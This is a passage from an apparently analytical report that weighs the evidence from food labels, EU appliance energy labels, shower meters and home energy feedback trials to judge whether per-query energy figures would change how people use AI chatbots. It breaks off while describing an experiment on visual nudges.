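The Cochrane review found a smaller gap between laboratory and real-world effects for calorie counts. The average effect on choice was 0.29 standard deviations in ordinary laboratories, 0.07 in laboratories that imitated a shop or restaurant, and 0.05 in real restaurants. The ordinary laboratory effect was about six times the restaurant effect, but the laboratory figure came from only two trials and the differences between settings were not statistically significant. Making the laboratory resemble a shop or restaurant seems to remove much of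 the exaggeration.

Attention is one likely reason for the gap. Participants in a laboratory have little else to look at, whereas shoppers may be in a hurry, following a list or looking after children. If everyone notices a label in the laboratory but only a third do in a shop, the effect falls to a third even before habit, price or taste plays any part.

### A number or a grade

The most effective label in the French trial was Nutri-Score, which grades food with a coloured letter from A to E. Purchases of products in the top third of their category for nutritional quality rose by 14%. A letter lets a shopper compare two products without knowing how many grams of sugar or salt are too many.

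Menu studies give some support for adding an explanation to a bare number. *The effects of policy actions to improve population dietary patterns* summarises a review by Sinclair and colleagues, in which people chose 31 fewer calories when shown calorie counts alone, which was not statistically significant, and 67 fewer (interval 18 to 117) when the counts came with some context or interpretation. Because that interval includes 31, these results do not establish that adding context increased the effect.

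The newer Cochrane review found no difference between plain calorie counts, counts with information on other nutrients, and counts with the amount of exercise needed to burn off the calories. England's rule included the 2,000-calorie guideline and still had no detectable effect on purchases. Context may matter more for AI energy, because people have less to compare the figure with. Polden and colleagues cite American research in which 64% to 73% of people could accurately state how many calories they need in a day, but there is no similar daily guideline for electricity used by AI.

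Numerical labels can sometimes change what people buy in supermarkets too. Clarke and colleagues describe a British study of labels that showed calories and other nutrients on the front of store-brand biscuits, soft drinks and breakfast cereals. Calories bought from those products fell by 9.5% in the year after the labels appeared. The study had no randomised comparison, and shoppers could have bought more of other brands instead. A second British study compared retailers that introduced such labels with others that did not, and found a fall across labelled and unlabelled products combined.

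In the Nutri-Score trial, purchases of the healthiest products rose, but the trial found no effect on purchases of medium-quality, low-quality or unlabelled ones. The average quality of a shopping basket can improve this way without anything being removed from it. If a good energy grade similarly led people to use an efficient AI model more often without using inefficient ones less, the average energy per query would fall but total electricity use would rise.

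## The EU energy label: what shoppers did

Appliance labels describe electricity use, so they are closer in subject to per-query disclosure than calorie counts are. But a household chooses a fridge once and uses it for about 14 years, so a label that changes the purchase keeps saving electricity without further effort, and the buyer benefits through lower bills. An AI user would have to choose again with every query, or at least leave a smaller model selected, and doesn't pay for the electricity directly. The AI user's choice is easier in one respect, because a smaller model usually costs no more, while an efficient fridge often does.

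### How an appliance gets its class

Manufacturers test each model under set conditions and calculate an *energy efficiency index* from the result. Andor, Gerster and Sommer (2017), in *Consumer Inattention, Heuristic Thinking and the Role of Energy Labels*, explain that the index for fridges depends on the type and size of the fridge as well as its electricity use. In simplified form:

**index = 100 × electricity the fridge uses in a year ÷ reference use for a fridge of that type and size**

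A lower index is better. In 2015, a fridge needed an index below 42 for class A+, below 33 for A++ and below 22 for A+++.

Because the label adjusts for size, a better class doesn't always mean lower consumption. For example, a large fridge that uses 160 kWh a year against a reference of 500 kWh has an index of 32 and is rated A++. A small fridge that uses 100 kWh against a reference of 250 kWh has an index of 40 and is rated only A+, although it uses much less electricity.

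The label also shows annual consumption in kilowatt-hours, so a careful shopper could ignore the letter. The label doesn't show the running cost. In *Understanding the label on washer dryers*, Ireland's energy authority, SEAI, tells shoppers to multiply the kilowatt-hours by the unit price of electricity, about 40 cents.

### Crowded classes and the return to A to G

The original scale ran from A to G. As appliances improved, a 2010 directive allowed three more classes above A. Minimum standards also banned the least efficient models, and from July 2012 no new fridge rated below A+ could enter the EU market. A+ sounds excellent, but it was now the worst class available. In its *Job Aid Card* for shop staff, Britain's Department of Energy and Climate Change warned that customers found it hard to understand the difference between A++ and A+++.

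In 2020, the EU's auditors concluded that the labels "no longer always help consumers to differentiate between products", according to *Revision of EU energy product legislation*, a briefing for the European Parliament by Dalli and Lotito. A 2017 law had already ordered a return to the A to G scale. The new labels for fridges, washing machines, dishwashers and televisions appeared in shops on 1 March 2021, and those for lamps followed in September. The new scale is stricter and the tests often changed too, so a machine once rated A+++ might now be a B or C.

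The 2017 law is meant to keep the top of the scale from filling up again. The European Commission must set the classes so that no product is expected to earn an A at first, and most models are not expected to reach A for at least ten years. The Commission's *Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2017/1369* (2026) shows how hard this is to predict. Within six years, 90% of the washing machine models in the EU's product database had reached class A. Televisions and monitors improved more slowly than the Commission expected, and a quarter of those models are in class G.

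Updating a label is also slow. The revisions adopted in 2019 took four to five years from the start of the review to publication. By June 2026 the EU had revised only six of its 15 product labels, and ovens, air conditioners and water heaters still had the old scale.

An AI label could not work on this timetable. If energy per query keeps falling as fast as Google reported, classes with fixed limits might fill up before the label took effect. Hugging Face's relative grades avoid this problem, but a model whose energy use has not changed can lose a star because a rival improved.

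### Stated use and compliance

Most Europeans say they use the label. In a 2024 Eurobarometer, an EU opinion survey, 75% said it directly influences which home appliances they buy. The European Commission's 2026 report also drew on a survey of 20,073 people in ten countries who had recently bought a labelled product. More than 90% found the label easy to understand, and 62% said they had used the main energy information on it. About 90% of recent buyers of large kitchen and laundry appliances who had seen the label said they had used it to decide.

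These numbers show that people know the label and that they notice it far more than they notice calorie counts. The numbers do not measure what people would have bought without the label. Someone who checks that a fridge they already want has a decent grade can truthfully say they used the label. Similarly, some New York diners said they had used calorie counts but bought no fewer calories.

The Commission estimates that minimum standards and labels together saved the average household about €317 on its energy bills in 2024. It attributes an average of 27% of the savings to labels, which would be about €86. However, the estimate comes from an accounting exercise that assumes what people would have bought without the policies.

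Manufacturers grade most products themselves. In an EU-funded project, national authorities checked six product groups and found faults in the label display or paperwork for 82% of products in shops and 97% of those online. Of the 265 products they tested in laboratories, 43% had energy performance problems beyond the permitted tolerance. Inspectors target products they already suspect, so these rates are probably much higher than in the market as a whole.

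A laboratory test of an appliance typically costs €1,000 to €10,000 per model. AI companies would presumably report their own figures, as appliance makers do, but inspectors couldn't test a closed AI model without the company's help, as they can with a washing machine they buy.

Under the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), manufacturers would no longer have to put a printed label in every box, where the buyer finds it only after paying. Shops would still have to display the label, but could do so on a screen. After a change of scale, they could sell products with the old label for another 12 months. *EU announces plans to make energy labeling more digital, flexible* (de Briant, 2026) reported expected savings of about €125 million a year.

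The Commission decided against a purely digital label, partly because it had no behavioural studies of what would happen in the sector if labels moved entirely online. The product database gives some reason for caution about such a move. It contains about two million models and anyone can search it, but few people know about it, and most visitors arrive by scanning a code on the label.

### Trials that added running costs

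Field trials give better evidence than surveys because they record what people buy. Shops in Europe must display the EU label, so the trials there could not remove it and instead tested whether adding the running cost in money made any further difference.

Kallbekken, Sælen and Hermansen (2013) worked with an electrical retailer in Norway for their study *Bridging the Energy Efficiency Gap*. Some shops showed the lifetime energy cost of each appliance and trained staff to explain it. The tumble driers sold in those shops used 4.9% less energy on average. Training alone gave a 3.4% reduction, which was not statistically significant, so the cost label itself may have added little. There was no significant effect for fridge-freezers.

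The combined effect on driers was over 12% in the first three months and then declined. Most customers buy a drier only once in many years, so they can hardly have grown tired of the label. The effect more likely declined because staff gradually stopped mentioning running costs, though chance may also have contributed. A chatbot has no sales staff, but its users could lose interest in a figure they see many times a day.

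The British government and the Behavioural Insights Team, a company that tests policies based on psychology, ran a randomised trial at 38 John Lewis department stores from September 2013 to February 2014. Half of the stores displayed lifetime running costs beside the EU label. The Behavioural Insights Team reports that the washer dryers sold in those stores used on average 6.64 kWh a year less than those sold in the other stores, a saving worth about €2.70 a year at SEAI's price. K&B News' *Trial partnered with Department of Energy and Climate Change* gives the reduction as 0.7%. The trial found no significant effect for washing machines or tumble dryers.

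The Behavioural Insights Team seems to overstate the result in calling this robust evidence for washer dryers. With three products and the usual 5% threshold, there is a 14% chance that at least one result will look significant even if the information has no effect. The reduction was larger outside town centres, at 15.26 kWh a year, but splitting the results by location makes a chance finding more likely.

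An Irish trial labelled tumble dryers in four shops with their five-year running costs. *The Effects of Energy Cost Labelling on Appliance Purchasing Decisions* reports that the average energy use of the dryers sold fell, but the fall was not statistically significant, and the experiment had several limitations.

| Trial | Added to the EU label | Product | Energy use of products sold |
|---|---|---|---|
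| Norway | Lifetime cost and staff training | Tumble driers | 4.9% lower |
| Norway | Lifetime cost and staff training | Fridge-freezers | No significant effect |
| UK | Lifetime cost | Washer dryers | 0.7% lower |
| UK | Lifetime cost | Washing machines, tumble dryers | No significant effect |
| Ireland | Five-year cost | Tumble dryers | No significant effect |

These results look weaker than those in the wider literature. According to a review by Brocklehurst, most studies of running-cost information found a significant increase in sales of efficient products. But that review includes both choices in online experiments and purchases in shops, and people in an experiment are probably more attentive to the information.

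An Australian government trial randomly assigned visitors to an online retailer's website to see the standard energy label, a new label, or no label. The new label showed how much money a buyer could avoid losing by choosing that appliance over a one-star model of the same size, such as $1,700 over the life of a four-star fridge. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2025) reports that labels had positive effects on shoppers' behaviour, large enough for policymakers to consider. Because some shoppers saw no label, this trial is better evidence for labels in general than the European trials, which could measure only the effect of adding a second label.

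### The letter and the kilowatt-hours

A letter grade is easy to use, but it can make a trivial difference look important. Andor and colleagues asked about 5,000 heads of German households to choose between pairs of imaginary fridges. In one pair, the fridges used 153 and 154 kWh a year, but the first was rated A++ and the second A+ because the class boundary fell between them. The A++ fridge cost €30 more. Saving 1 kWh a year for 14 years is worth about €4 at the German price of 29 cents per kWh, yet 65% chose the A++ fridge.

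Another pair of fridges had the same class but used 160 and 200 kWh. The more efficient one cost €70 more but would save about €160 over 14 years, and 71% of participants chose it. When a similar pair had the same differences in price and consumption but also different classes, 85% chose the efficient fridge. The difference in class may therefore have changed the choice of about 14% of participants. Most people took at least some account of consumption, since 71% chose the efficient fridge even when the classes were identical.

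Adding the annual running cost made people rely less on the letter. The share who paid €30 for the nearly worthless A++ fell by 4 percentage points, and the share who chose the more efficient fridge when both had the same class rose by 7 points. In pairs that imitated ordinary shop choices, the cost information increased efficient choices by 3 points. Other details, such as noise and capacity, reduced them by 2 points.

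Participants who did not know the price of electricity were more likely to pay extra for a better letter grade, and university graduates were less likely. Supporters of Germany's Green party were about as likely as others to do so. This suggests that people used the letter more as a shortcut than as a way to show concern for the environment. The choices were hypothetical and nobody had to pay the extra €30, so the study is better evidence of how people read a label than of how many would buy the efficient fridge.

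The same shortcut would affect an AI label. Two models could use almost the same energy and get different grades. Manufacturers have responded to class limits by designing fridges that only just reach a better class. Showing the energy figure instead would avoid the jump between classes, but few chatbot users would know whether saving 0.1 Wh matters. Showing the cost would hardly help, since at 29 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity for a 0.3 Wh answer costs less than a hundredth of a cent.

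### Information about light bulbs and cars

In *Evaluating Behaviorally Motivated Policy*, Allcott and Taubinsky (2015) tested information about energy costs, without any letter grade, in two American experiments, one online and one in shops. They told people about the costs of incandescent bulbs and compact fluorescent lamps (CFLs), which use much less electricity. The information raised the amount people in the online experiment would pay for a CFL by $2.30, according to J-PAL's *The Lightbulb Paradox*. It had no detectable effect on which bulbs people bought in the shops.

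Many participants in both experiments still preferred incandescent bulbs after seeing the information. Some may have disliked the light from CFLs or how long CFLs took to warm up. If so, their choice was not a mistake that better information could correct.

*Are Consumers Poorly Informed about Fuel Economy?* (Allcott and Knittel, 2019) reports two experiments that gave new-car shoppers information about fuel economy. The information did not change the average fuel economy of the cars they bought. The Ford-MIT Alliance funded the work, as Allcott and Knittel (2017) acknowledge in an earlier version. A car manufacturer would welcome their conclusion that American fuel economy standards were stricter than a lack of information could justify. That is a reason to look for independent replications, but not to dismiss the experiments.

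The result is discouraging for per-query disclosure because drivers spend far more on fuel than anyone spends on electricity for AI answers. But car buyers may already have known roughly how much fuel each car would use, or cared more about size and comfort. Most AI users have no idea how much energy their queries take, so a figure would at least give them new information, though they might not act on it.

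### Why better sales do not prove that labels work

European shops sell far more efficient appliances than they did 20 years ago, but minimum standards, technical progress and prices changed along with the labels. After the 2012 ban on fridges rated below A+, almost all fridges sold would eventually have been rated A+ or better even if every shopper had ignored the label.

In *How effective are EU minimum energy performance standards and energy labels*, Schleich, Durand and Brugger (2021) tried to separate the effect of the policies from that of technical progress, using data on fridges and fridge-freezers from eight EU countries between 2007 and 2017. Standards and labels together raised the market share of appliances rated A+ or better by about 15 to 38 percentage points, depending on the country. The share was also rising by 5 to 10 points a year for other reasons, which over four years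 would add 20 to 40 points, about as much as the two policies together. Someone who compared sales before and after a new label without allowing for this trend could credit the label with the whole increase.

Even this study estimates only the combined effect of standards and labels. How much each contributed matters for AI because a disclosure rule would not ban inefficient models. If standards produced most of the gain in appliances, as the Commission's 27% estimate for labels implies, the total gain is weak evidence of what disclosure alone could achieve.

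The effect of prices is harder to separate from that of the label. The European Commission cites a 2025 study by Anne Kesselring, which found that the label shifts consumers' choices and that prices fall as more producers offer models in the better classes. A researcher who ignores prices might attribute sales to the label when people bought a machine because it was cheaper. But removing the whole effect of prices could hide part of the label's benefit, because the label may have encouraged the competition that lowered them.

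Several kinds of evidence could isolate the effect on shoppers:

- A retailer could randomly show or hide labels online where the law allows it, as in Australia, and record purchases.
- Researchers could compare sales of two models with nearly equal consumption on either side of a class limit, allowing for differences in price and features.
- The change of scale in 2021 gave existing machines new letters without altering the machines, so researchers could examine whether those with worse letters lost sales to those with better ones.

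The last two methods need sales figures for each product model. Manufacturers do not have to enter these in the EU's product database, so researchers must get them elsewhere. An AI provider already knows which AI model answered each query. When a new label or figure appears, a law could require the provider to tell researchers how many queries each model answered.

### The vacuum cleaner case

An energy class is useful only if the test behind it resembles ordinary use. From September 2014, vacuum cleaners sold in the EU had to carry an energy label based on tests with an empty dust container. Dyson, which makes bagless vacuum cleaners, objected that machines with bags perform worse as the bags fill up, so the label would mislead buyers. Dyson lost its court challenge in 2015 but won an appeal in 2017, which sent the case back to the lower court. That court, the General Court of the European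 Union, annulled the labelling rules on 8 November 2018 (*The General Court annuls the regulation on the energy labelling*, 2018).

The dispute was about whether a vacuum cleaner test must be realistic or repeatable. The energy labelling directive required information about energy consumption "during use". The Commission argued that, according to research by a European standards body, only tests with an empty dust container were reliable enough for comparing results from different laboratories. In *Dyson v Commission* (2018), the General Court of the European Union held that the container had to be filled to some level and that the results had to be scientifically valid. Since the Commission's test failed the first condition, the court did not decide whether it met the second. The judges said that if no test could meet both, the Commission could propose changing the directive.

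The court annulled all of the rules because every figure on the label depended on the test. Buyers could not have learned about the problem from the label. In July 2018, The Irish News' *European court rejects Dyson challenge over vacuum clean energy labels* (2018) reported a separate ruling that sellers did not have to tell customers about the empty bags and that the rules did not permit extra information.

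Later tests suggest the empty container made little difference on average. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2023), an unadopted draft, cites an industry finding that a partly filled container lowers the share of dust picked up from carpet by 1.4 percentage points. Tests by the German consumer organisation Stiftung Warentest gave similar results. But these results do not refute Dyson's complaint, because an average can hide larger losses in some machines, and dust pick-up is not the same as energy use.

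Dyson also sought €176.1 million in damages but finally lost, because the Commission's error was excusable given how complex the problem was (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Energy labelling of vacuum cleaners*, 2024). By June 2026 the EU still had no new label for vacuum cleaners.

The mismatch can be much larger for AI. Hugging Face's test, which runs requests one at a time, gave a result about 43 times that of a busy-service benchmark for the same model. If an AI label law also required figures for actual use, a company whose models benefit a lot from batching could challenge the one-at-a-time test much as Dyson challenged the empty-container test. Testing on a busy server would be more realistic, but the law would have to fix the number of simultaneous requests and the length of the answers so that laboratories could repeat the test.

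A per-query figure based on a provider's own records would avoid Dyson's objection, but it would make comparisons between providers less fair. The vacuum cleaner case suggests that legislators should decide how to balance realism against repeatability before the label is in use, because otherwise a court may decide afterwards.

### What a class compares

An energy class makes sense when the products do the same job. The directive in force during the Dyson case allowed a label only where "products with equivalent functionality" differed widely in performance. Two fridges of the same size both keep food cold, so a buyer can usually choose the more efficient one with no sacrifice, though it may cost more.

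Labels seem to matter less when products differ in other ways. About 70% of television and monitor buyers found the label helpful, while roughly 90% of kitchen and laundry appliance buyers said they had used it. The European Commission notes that screen size and resolution matter to television buyers, and suspects that demand for large, sharp screens helps explain why so many models remain in the worst energy classes.

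AI models differ in ability more than televisions do. A small model might correct the grammar of an email as well as a large one but miss an error in a long contract. A class based only on energy would favour the small model for both tasks. Hugging Face's stars have this weakness because they don't measure the quality of the answers.

The draft rules for vacuum cleaners suggest a partial solution. The proposed energy label leaves out cleaning performance, but separate rules would ban machines that pick up less than 70% of the dust from a carpet in the test. The label would therefore compare only machines that clean well enough. An AI label could similarly grade only models that meet a minimum standard on a given task. This would be practical for tasks with clearly correct answers, such as extracting dates from invoices, but people would disagree about the pass mark for advice or creative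 writing. A model would also need a separate grade for each task.

Another option is to adjust for ability, as the fridge index adjusts for size. Regulators could, for instance, set a higher reference for reasoning models and grade them on their own scale. But a reasoning model could then earn an A while using 30 times as much energy as an ordinary model with a C. Someone who took the A to mean low consumption would make the same mistake as the buyer of the large A++ fridge, but the difference in energy would be far larger.

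A number beside each answer would show that the reasoning model used more energy, but not whether the extra improved the answer. To find out, the user would have to send the same question to the smaller model and be able to judge which answer was better.

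## Feedback shown while people use energy

A figure beside every AI answer would give people *feedback*, or information about their own use, as an electricity meter does and an appliance label does not. In household trials, feedback has cut energy use by anything from almost nothing to more than a fifth, depending largely on what the figure covers and when people see it.

### A meter in the shower

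The largest well-tested effect comes from showers. *Overcoming Salience Bias* (Tiefenbeck, Goette and colleagues, 2018) describes a randomised trial in which 697 Swiss households fitted a small meter between the shower hose and the showerhead. For the first ten showers, the meter showed only the water temperature. After that, about two-thirds of the households also saw how much water and energy the current shower had used so far, a grade from A to G, and a polar bear on an ice floe that shrank as the total rose. The control group still saw only the temperature.

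Before the live figures appeared, an average shower lasted about four minutes and used 2.6 kWh. The figures reduced energy use per shower by about 0.59 kWh, or 22%, compared with the control group. The full reduction appeared in the first shower with the figures and showed no sign of fading over two months. People showered as often as before but finished about 51 seconds sooner, which accounts for almost all of the saving. They barely changed the flow or temperature.

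Half of the households with live figures also saw how much water the previous shower had used. This made no measurable difference, even in two-person homes, where one partner could check on the other.

Heavy users saved the most energy. The fifth of households that had used the most energy per shower saved an estimated 1.4 kWh per shower, while the fifth that had used the least saved about 0.1 kWh.

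An earlier trial gave customers from the same pool feedback on their whole home's electricity use and saved 0.2 kWh per household a day. Tiefenbeck and colleagues estimate that the shower meter would save 1.2 kWh a day in an average Swiss household. Differences between the people in the two trials cannot explain much of this gap. Part of it may be due to the amount of energy needed to heat water.

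### Hotel guests who had not volunteered

The Swiss households had volunteered for the trial and had read in the instructions that the meter would help them monitor their energy use. Volunteers may respond more than other people would. The research group therefore put the same meters in 265 rooms at six Swiss hotels from February to April 2016. Meters in about 60% of the rooms, chosen at random, showed the live figures, and the rest showed only the temperature. Guests did not know about the experiment in advance and paid nothing extra for hot water.

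In a study of 19,596 hotel showers, guests who saw their energy use while showering used 0.215 kWh less per shower than guests in other rooms, who averaged 1.88 kWh. This was a reduction of 11.4%. The guests didn't pay directly for the energy, and chatbot users don't either, so the result is encouraging for per-query disclosure.

The researchers argue that hotel guests saved less than the households mainly because they used less to begin with. At home, each extra kilowatt-hour of earlier use had raised the saving by 0.32 kWh. Hotel guests started out using 0.74 kWh less per shower, so they would be expected to save 0.24 kWh less (0.32 × 0.74). That is almost exactly how far their saving fell below the 0.46 kWh that households saved in their first three showers.

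The researchers think hotel showers used less energy largely because of water-saving showerheads. But the showerheads don't explain why guests saved 11% when households saved 18% in their first three showers. They reduce the energy saved per minute, but someone who cuts a shower by a fifth still saves a fifth of its energy. Volunteering may explain some of the difference. Guests stayed only one or a few nights, so the trial cannot show whether the effect would last. Two of the researchers co-founded the company that makes the meters, although neither analysed the data.

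### Letters that compare neighbours

Feedback that arrives weeks later has a much smaller effect. The American company Opower sends households letters about their past energy use. Each letter compares the household with 100 neighbours whose homes have a similar floor area and the same type of heating, and gives advice on saving energy (J-PAL, *Opower*). Allcott (2011), in *Social norms and energy conservation*, analysed randomised trials with 600,000 households and found that the letters cut energy use by an average of 2.0%. The tenth of households that used the most energy cut their use by 6.3%, and the tenth that used the least cut theirs by only 0.3%.

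The letters also seem to work partly as reminders. Allcott's working paper *Social Norms and Energy Conservation* describes an earlier trial in Minnesota in which some households received a letter only every three months. Their savings shrank between letters and grew again when the next one came.

### Displays for the whole home

A home display shows a household's total electricity use across all appliances as it happens. Jessoe and Rapson (2013), in *Knowledge is (Less) Power*, tested whether a display helps people respond to prices. They randomly assigned 437 Connecticut households to three groups. The first was a control group, the second faced six short price rises in the summer of 2011, and the third faced the same price rises and also had a display. Households in the second and third groups received warning messages before each rise.

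During the price rises, households without a display cut their use by 0 to 7% and those with one by 8 to 22%, depending on the warning time and the method of analysis. With a day's warning and an extra 50 cents per kWh, households without a display used 7% less and those with one used 17% less. With only half an hour's warning, households without a display did not respond, even though the price rose by $1.25 per kWh. Those with a display used 8% less, but this reduction was not statistically significant.

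Of the 100 households assigned a display, 28 dropped out, mostly because of the installation visit. The 17% figure still includes them in the display group, so their departure did not inflate it. No group had a display without the price rises, which is a bigger limitation for the AI question. The trial shows that a display can help people respond to a price, but most chatbot users pay nothing for an individual query.

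Jessoe and Rapson think the displays taught people which appliances use the most electricity. The households that checked their displays most often also responded most, although they may have been keener to save anyway.

More recent trials measured displays without special prices. In *The impact of real-time energy consumption feedback on residential gas and electricity* (2025), researchers offered a display to a random half of the households. Gas use fell by 6.9% and electricity use by 2.2%. A survey suggested that the display worked mainly by drawing attention to the cost of energy. The OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation describes what is probably the same experiment in the Netherlands, and reports that the display was the only tool that produced a measurable saving.

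More detailed feedback may help people save more energy. *Disaggregate Consumption Feedback* (Gerster, Andor and Götte, 2026) found that households shown the energy use of individual appliances saved 5% more than those shown only a total for the home.

Some trials report much larger effects. *Information provision and energy consumption* describes a field experiment in which home displays cut electricity use by around 20%. Reductions this large are unusual in careful studies. Across 156 field trials of energy-saving information, the average reduction was 2% in trials with adequate controls and almost 10% in those without.

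### Whether the savings last

Evidence is mixed on whether the effect of live feedback lasts. *Real-time Feedback and Electricity Consumption* (Houde, Todd and colleagues) found that access to live feedback reduced household electricity use by 5.7% on average, but the reduction remained significant for at most four weeks.

Data from Britain's smart meters are more encouraging. Suppliers offer a free home display with each new meter. The UK government's *Monitoring smart meter energy savings using the National Energy Efficiency Data-Framework* (2024) compares homes that got smart meters between 2015 and 2018 with similar homes that kept their old ones. The median saving in the first year was 2.5% for electricity and 2.0% for gas. Groups of homes followed for three years still saved 2.4 to 2.9% of their electricity in the third year. Their gas savings that year ranged from 0.9 to 2.2% and had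 declined in some groups.

*Reviewing energy supplier evidence on impacts of smart metering* (Chan, Hardy and colleagues, 2023) combined seven studies by energy suppliers and estimated higher first-year savings, of 3.4% for electricity and 3.0% for gas. But four of the seven came from one supplier with unusually large savings. Counting those four as a single study lowers the estimates to 2.6% and 2.4%, close to the government's.

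Neither British estimate isolates the effect of the display. A smart meter also brings accurate bills and advice on saving energy, and people who accept one may already be more interested in cutting their use. Some customers got a meter without a display. Researchers who compared the two groups found no evidence that the saving depended on having a display, although customers had partly chosen which group they were in.

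It may soon be too late to measure how smart meters change energy use in Britain, because over two-thirds of eligible meters were already smart by the end of 2025. The energy department (DESNZ)'s evaluation plan, *Smart metering roll-out* (2026), relies mainly on surveys and interviews, partly because representative control groups have become hard to find. A government that wanted to know whether energy figures change how people use AI would do better to run a randomised trial before requiring the figures everywhere.

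### Why showers respond so much and AI queries might not

Several features of the shower meter probably explain its large effect. A shower is a single large use of energy, and the figure rises while the person can still stop. The person also knows how to limit it and can easily set a goal, such as finishing below 2 kWh. The trial did not vary these features separately, so it cannot show how much each contributes.

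AI queries differ from showers most in how much energy they use. A short answer that takes 0.3 Wh uses about as much as three hundredths of a second in the shower. The average saving per shower, 0.59 kWh, would power almost 2,000 such answers.

The timing is also worse, because a figure under a finished answer can influence only later queries. It is like a letter about last month's electricity, although it arrives much sooner. The shower trial doesn't show how well such late figures work, because nobody saw the previous shower's total without also seeing the live figure.

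A counter that rose while the model was writing would be closer to the shower meter, but a short answer leaves little time to react. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, a 300-token answer takes six seconds. A 5,000-token reasoning answer takes 100 seconds, which is long enough to notice the counter and press "stop". But stopping a reasoning model before it reaches its answer wastes the energy already used, whereas a shower cut short by a minute still gets someone clean.

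Even with enough time, an AI user has no action as simple as turning off the tap. The user can ask for a shorter answer, use a smaller model or not send the query, but a figure like "0.3 Wh" doesn't show which is best. Trying a smaller model wastes energy if the user then has to repeat the question to the large one.

It is also harder to set goals for AI queries than for showers. Tiefenbeck and colleagues gave households no target, but the fifth of people most inclined to track their progress towards goals saved about 0.74 kWh per shower, compared with 0.49 kWh for the fifth least inclined. They could compare today's shower with yesterday's because both served the same purpose. AI queries vary far more, so if today's answer used ten times as much energy as yesterday's, the user may have been wasteful or may have asked a harder question.

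Some of the shower results are also more encouraging for AI. Even the fifth of people least concerned about the environment saved almost 0.5 kWh per shower, so feedback does not work only on people who care about the environment. Heavy users saved the most, which could matter for AI because its electricity use is concentrated in a small share of requests. But people can often shorten a long shower without missing the extra minutes, and it isn't clear that the most demanding AI requests involve as much waste.

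### Designs that would meet more of the conditions

A law that required only an energy or compute figure under each finished answer would give a typical chatbot user none of the shower meter's main advantages. Other designs could provide some of them.

An estimate shown before the user sends a query could still affect the query, but it would often be wrong. The errors would matter less if the display compared two models, such as "large model 0.3 Wh, small model 0.08 Wh". If the answer turns out three times as long as expected, both figures are too low, but the small model still uses about a quarter as much energy, provided that both models would write about the same amount. The comparison also shows the user that they can save energy by choosing the small model.

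**A running total** would combine many tiny uses into one larger figure and let people set a goal. Someone who sends 20 short queries a day at 0.3 Wh each and five reasoning queries at 4.7 Wh each, Bahi's central value, would use about 30 Wh a day, four-fifths of it on the reasoning queries. A breakdown by type of query would show where the energy goes, as appliance-level figures do for a household. A 22% cut would save this person only about 6.5 Wh a day, roughly one-ninetieth of the average saving from a single shower.

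A monthly summary could compare each person's use with that of similar users, as Opower's letters do. It would be easy to add, but the reduction in use would probably be closer to the letters' 2% than to the shower meter's 22%, and some light users might use more after seeing the comparison.

**A live counter for long tasks** would be the closest equivalent to the shower meter. An agent may work for many minutes, so its user could watch the total rise and pause the task or switch to a smaller model. This would work best if the agent delivered usable results along the way, so that stopping early did not waste all its work.

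Showing any of these figures too often could make them less effective. Tiefenbeck and colleagues warn that if live feedback covers many parts of people's lives, they may pay less attention to each figure or become annoyed. A chatbot could show its estimate only for the most demanding tenth of requests. In Garland and Heneghan's university model, those requests account for most of the electricity used.

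## Experiments that showed AI users an energy figure

By late 2026, at least seven studies had shown energy or climate information to people who were using AI models or choosing between them. Only one, by Klesel and Messer, compared people who saw the information with a randomly assigned group who did not. It found a very large effect, but in an online task that took about ten minutes. The only study that counted people's queries before and after a figure appeared found that they sent more afterwards, but it followed just nine students for a week.

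### A choice between two graded models

Klesel and Messer recruited 365 British adults through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each participant had to choose one of two chatbot models before planning a week's holiday for two, on a budget of £2,000, with a chatbot's help. Both models had the same invented name, but one had five stars for performance and the other three. A random group of 173 also saw energy grades in the style of the EU label, an F for the five-star model and a B for the three-star one. The other 192 saw only the stars.

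Of the 192 people who did not see the grades, 9 (4.7%) chose the three-star model, compared with 68 of the 173 (39.3%) who saw them. The paper reports a chi-squared of 269.63, but these counts give about 65.5. The conclusion still holds, because even the lower value is far too high to put down to chance.

The Sustainable AI Group estimates that companies' smaller models use roughly a quarter of the energy of their larger ones. If the three-star model had used a quarter of the energy of the other, the grades would have cut energy use in the group that saw them by about 27%, which is more than live displays saved in Swiss showers.

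The effect would probably be much smaller in a real chatbot. The page with the two models stayed open for at least 30 seconds and had little else on it, so almost everyone must have seen the grades. Neither model was already selected, whereas chatbots usually open with a default that people can keep. If only a third of users noticed the grades, about the share of English diners who noticed calorie counts, the 27% would fall to 9%, even if those users responded as strongly as the participants did. The participants also weren't going on the holiday, so a poor plan would not have affected them.

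The experiment also tested a letter grade for each model, not the watt-hours for each answer. Letters can have a strong effect by themselves, as the German fridge experiment showed. The difference between "0.08 Wh" and "0.3 Wh" might look much smaller to most people than the difference between B and F, which are four classes apart.

The grades had more effect on people who said they felt responsible for saving energy and resources. However, they said so after the task, and choosing the efficient model may have made some of them feel more responsible.

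### Lower ratings for the efficient model

Participants didn't know that both models were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Among those who saw the grades, people who chose the B model were less satisfied than people who chose the F model, with median ratings of 5.33 and 6.00 out of 7. They also rated the accuracy and reliability of its answers slightly lower, at 5.00 compared with 5.33. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, in which people who expected worse answers thought they got them.

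It isn't clear that the energy grade affected the result. The B model also had three stars instead of five, and that alone could have lowered expectations. Participants chose their own models, so the people who picked the efficient one may be harder to please. A better test would give everyone the same model without stars and tell a random half that it was efficient.

If the grade lowers ratings, fewer people will stay with the efficient model, even when its answers are just as good. The effect could be larger in practice, because real small models sometimes give worse answers.

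Klesel and Messer also checked whether people who had made the green choice then used the chatbot more, as if they had earned it, an effect psychologists call *moral licensing*. The median number of prompts was 4.5 for the efficient model and 4.0 for the other, and the median number of tokens per prompt was almost the same. Neither difference was significant, but the study had very little chance of detecting one. Klesel and Messer put its *power*, the chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed, at 5.1% for the number of prompts. That is barely above the 5% chance that a test with the usual threshold gives a false alarm when there is no difference at all.

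An increase of that size would offset little of the energy saving. If users sent 12.5% more prompts to a model that uses a quarter of the energy per prompt, the saving would fall from 75% to about 72%.

### Giving up quality or speed

Starke, Dauth and colleagues asked 93 people, mostly students and young adults, to imagine using a chatbot (*Evaluating Visual Nudges and User Trade-Offs for Sustainable Computing in AI Interfaces*). Each person chose nine times among three ways of handling a request, such as writing a recipe or summarising a document. The options differed in speed, quality and environmental impact. Some participants, selected at random, also saw a drawing of a plant with each option: living for low impact, drooping for moderate and dead for high.

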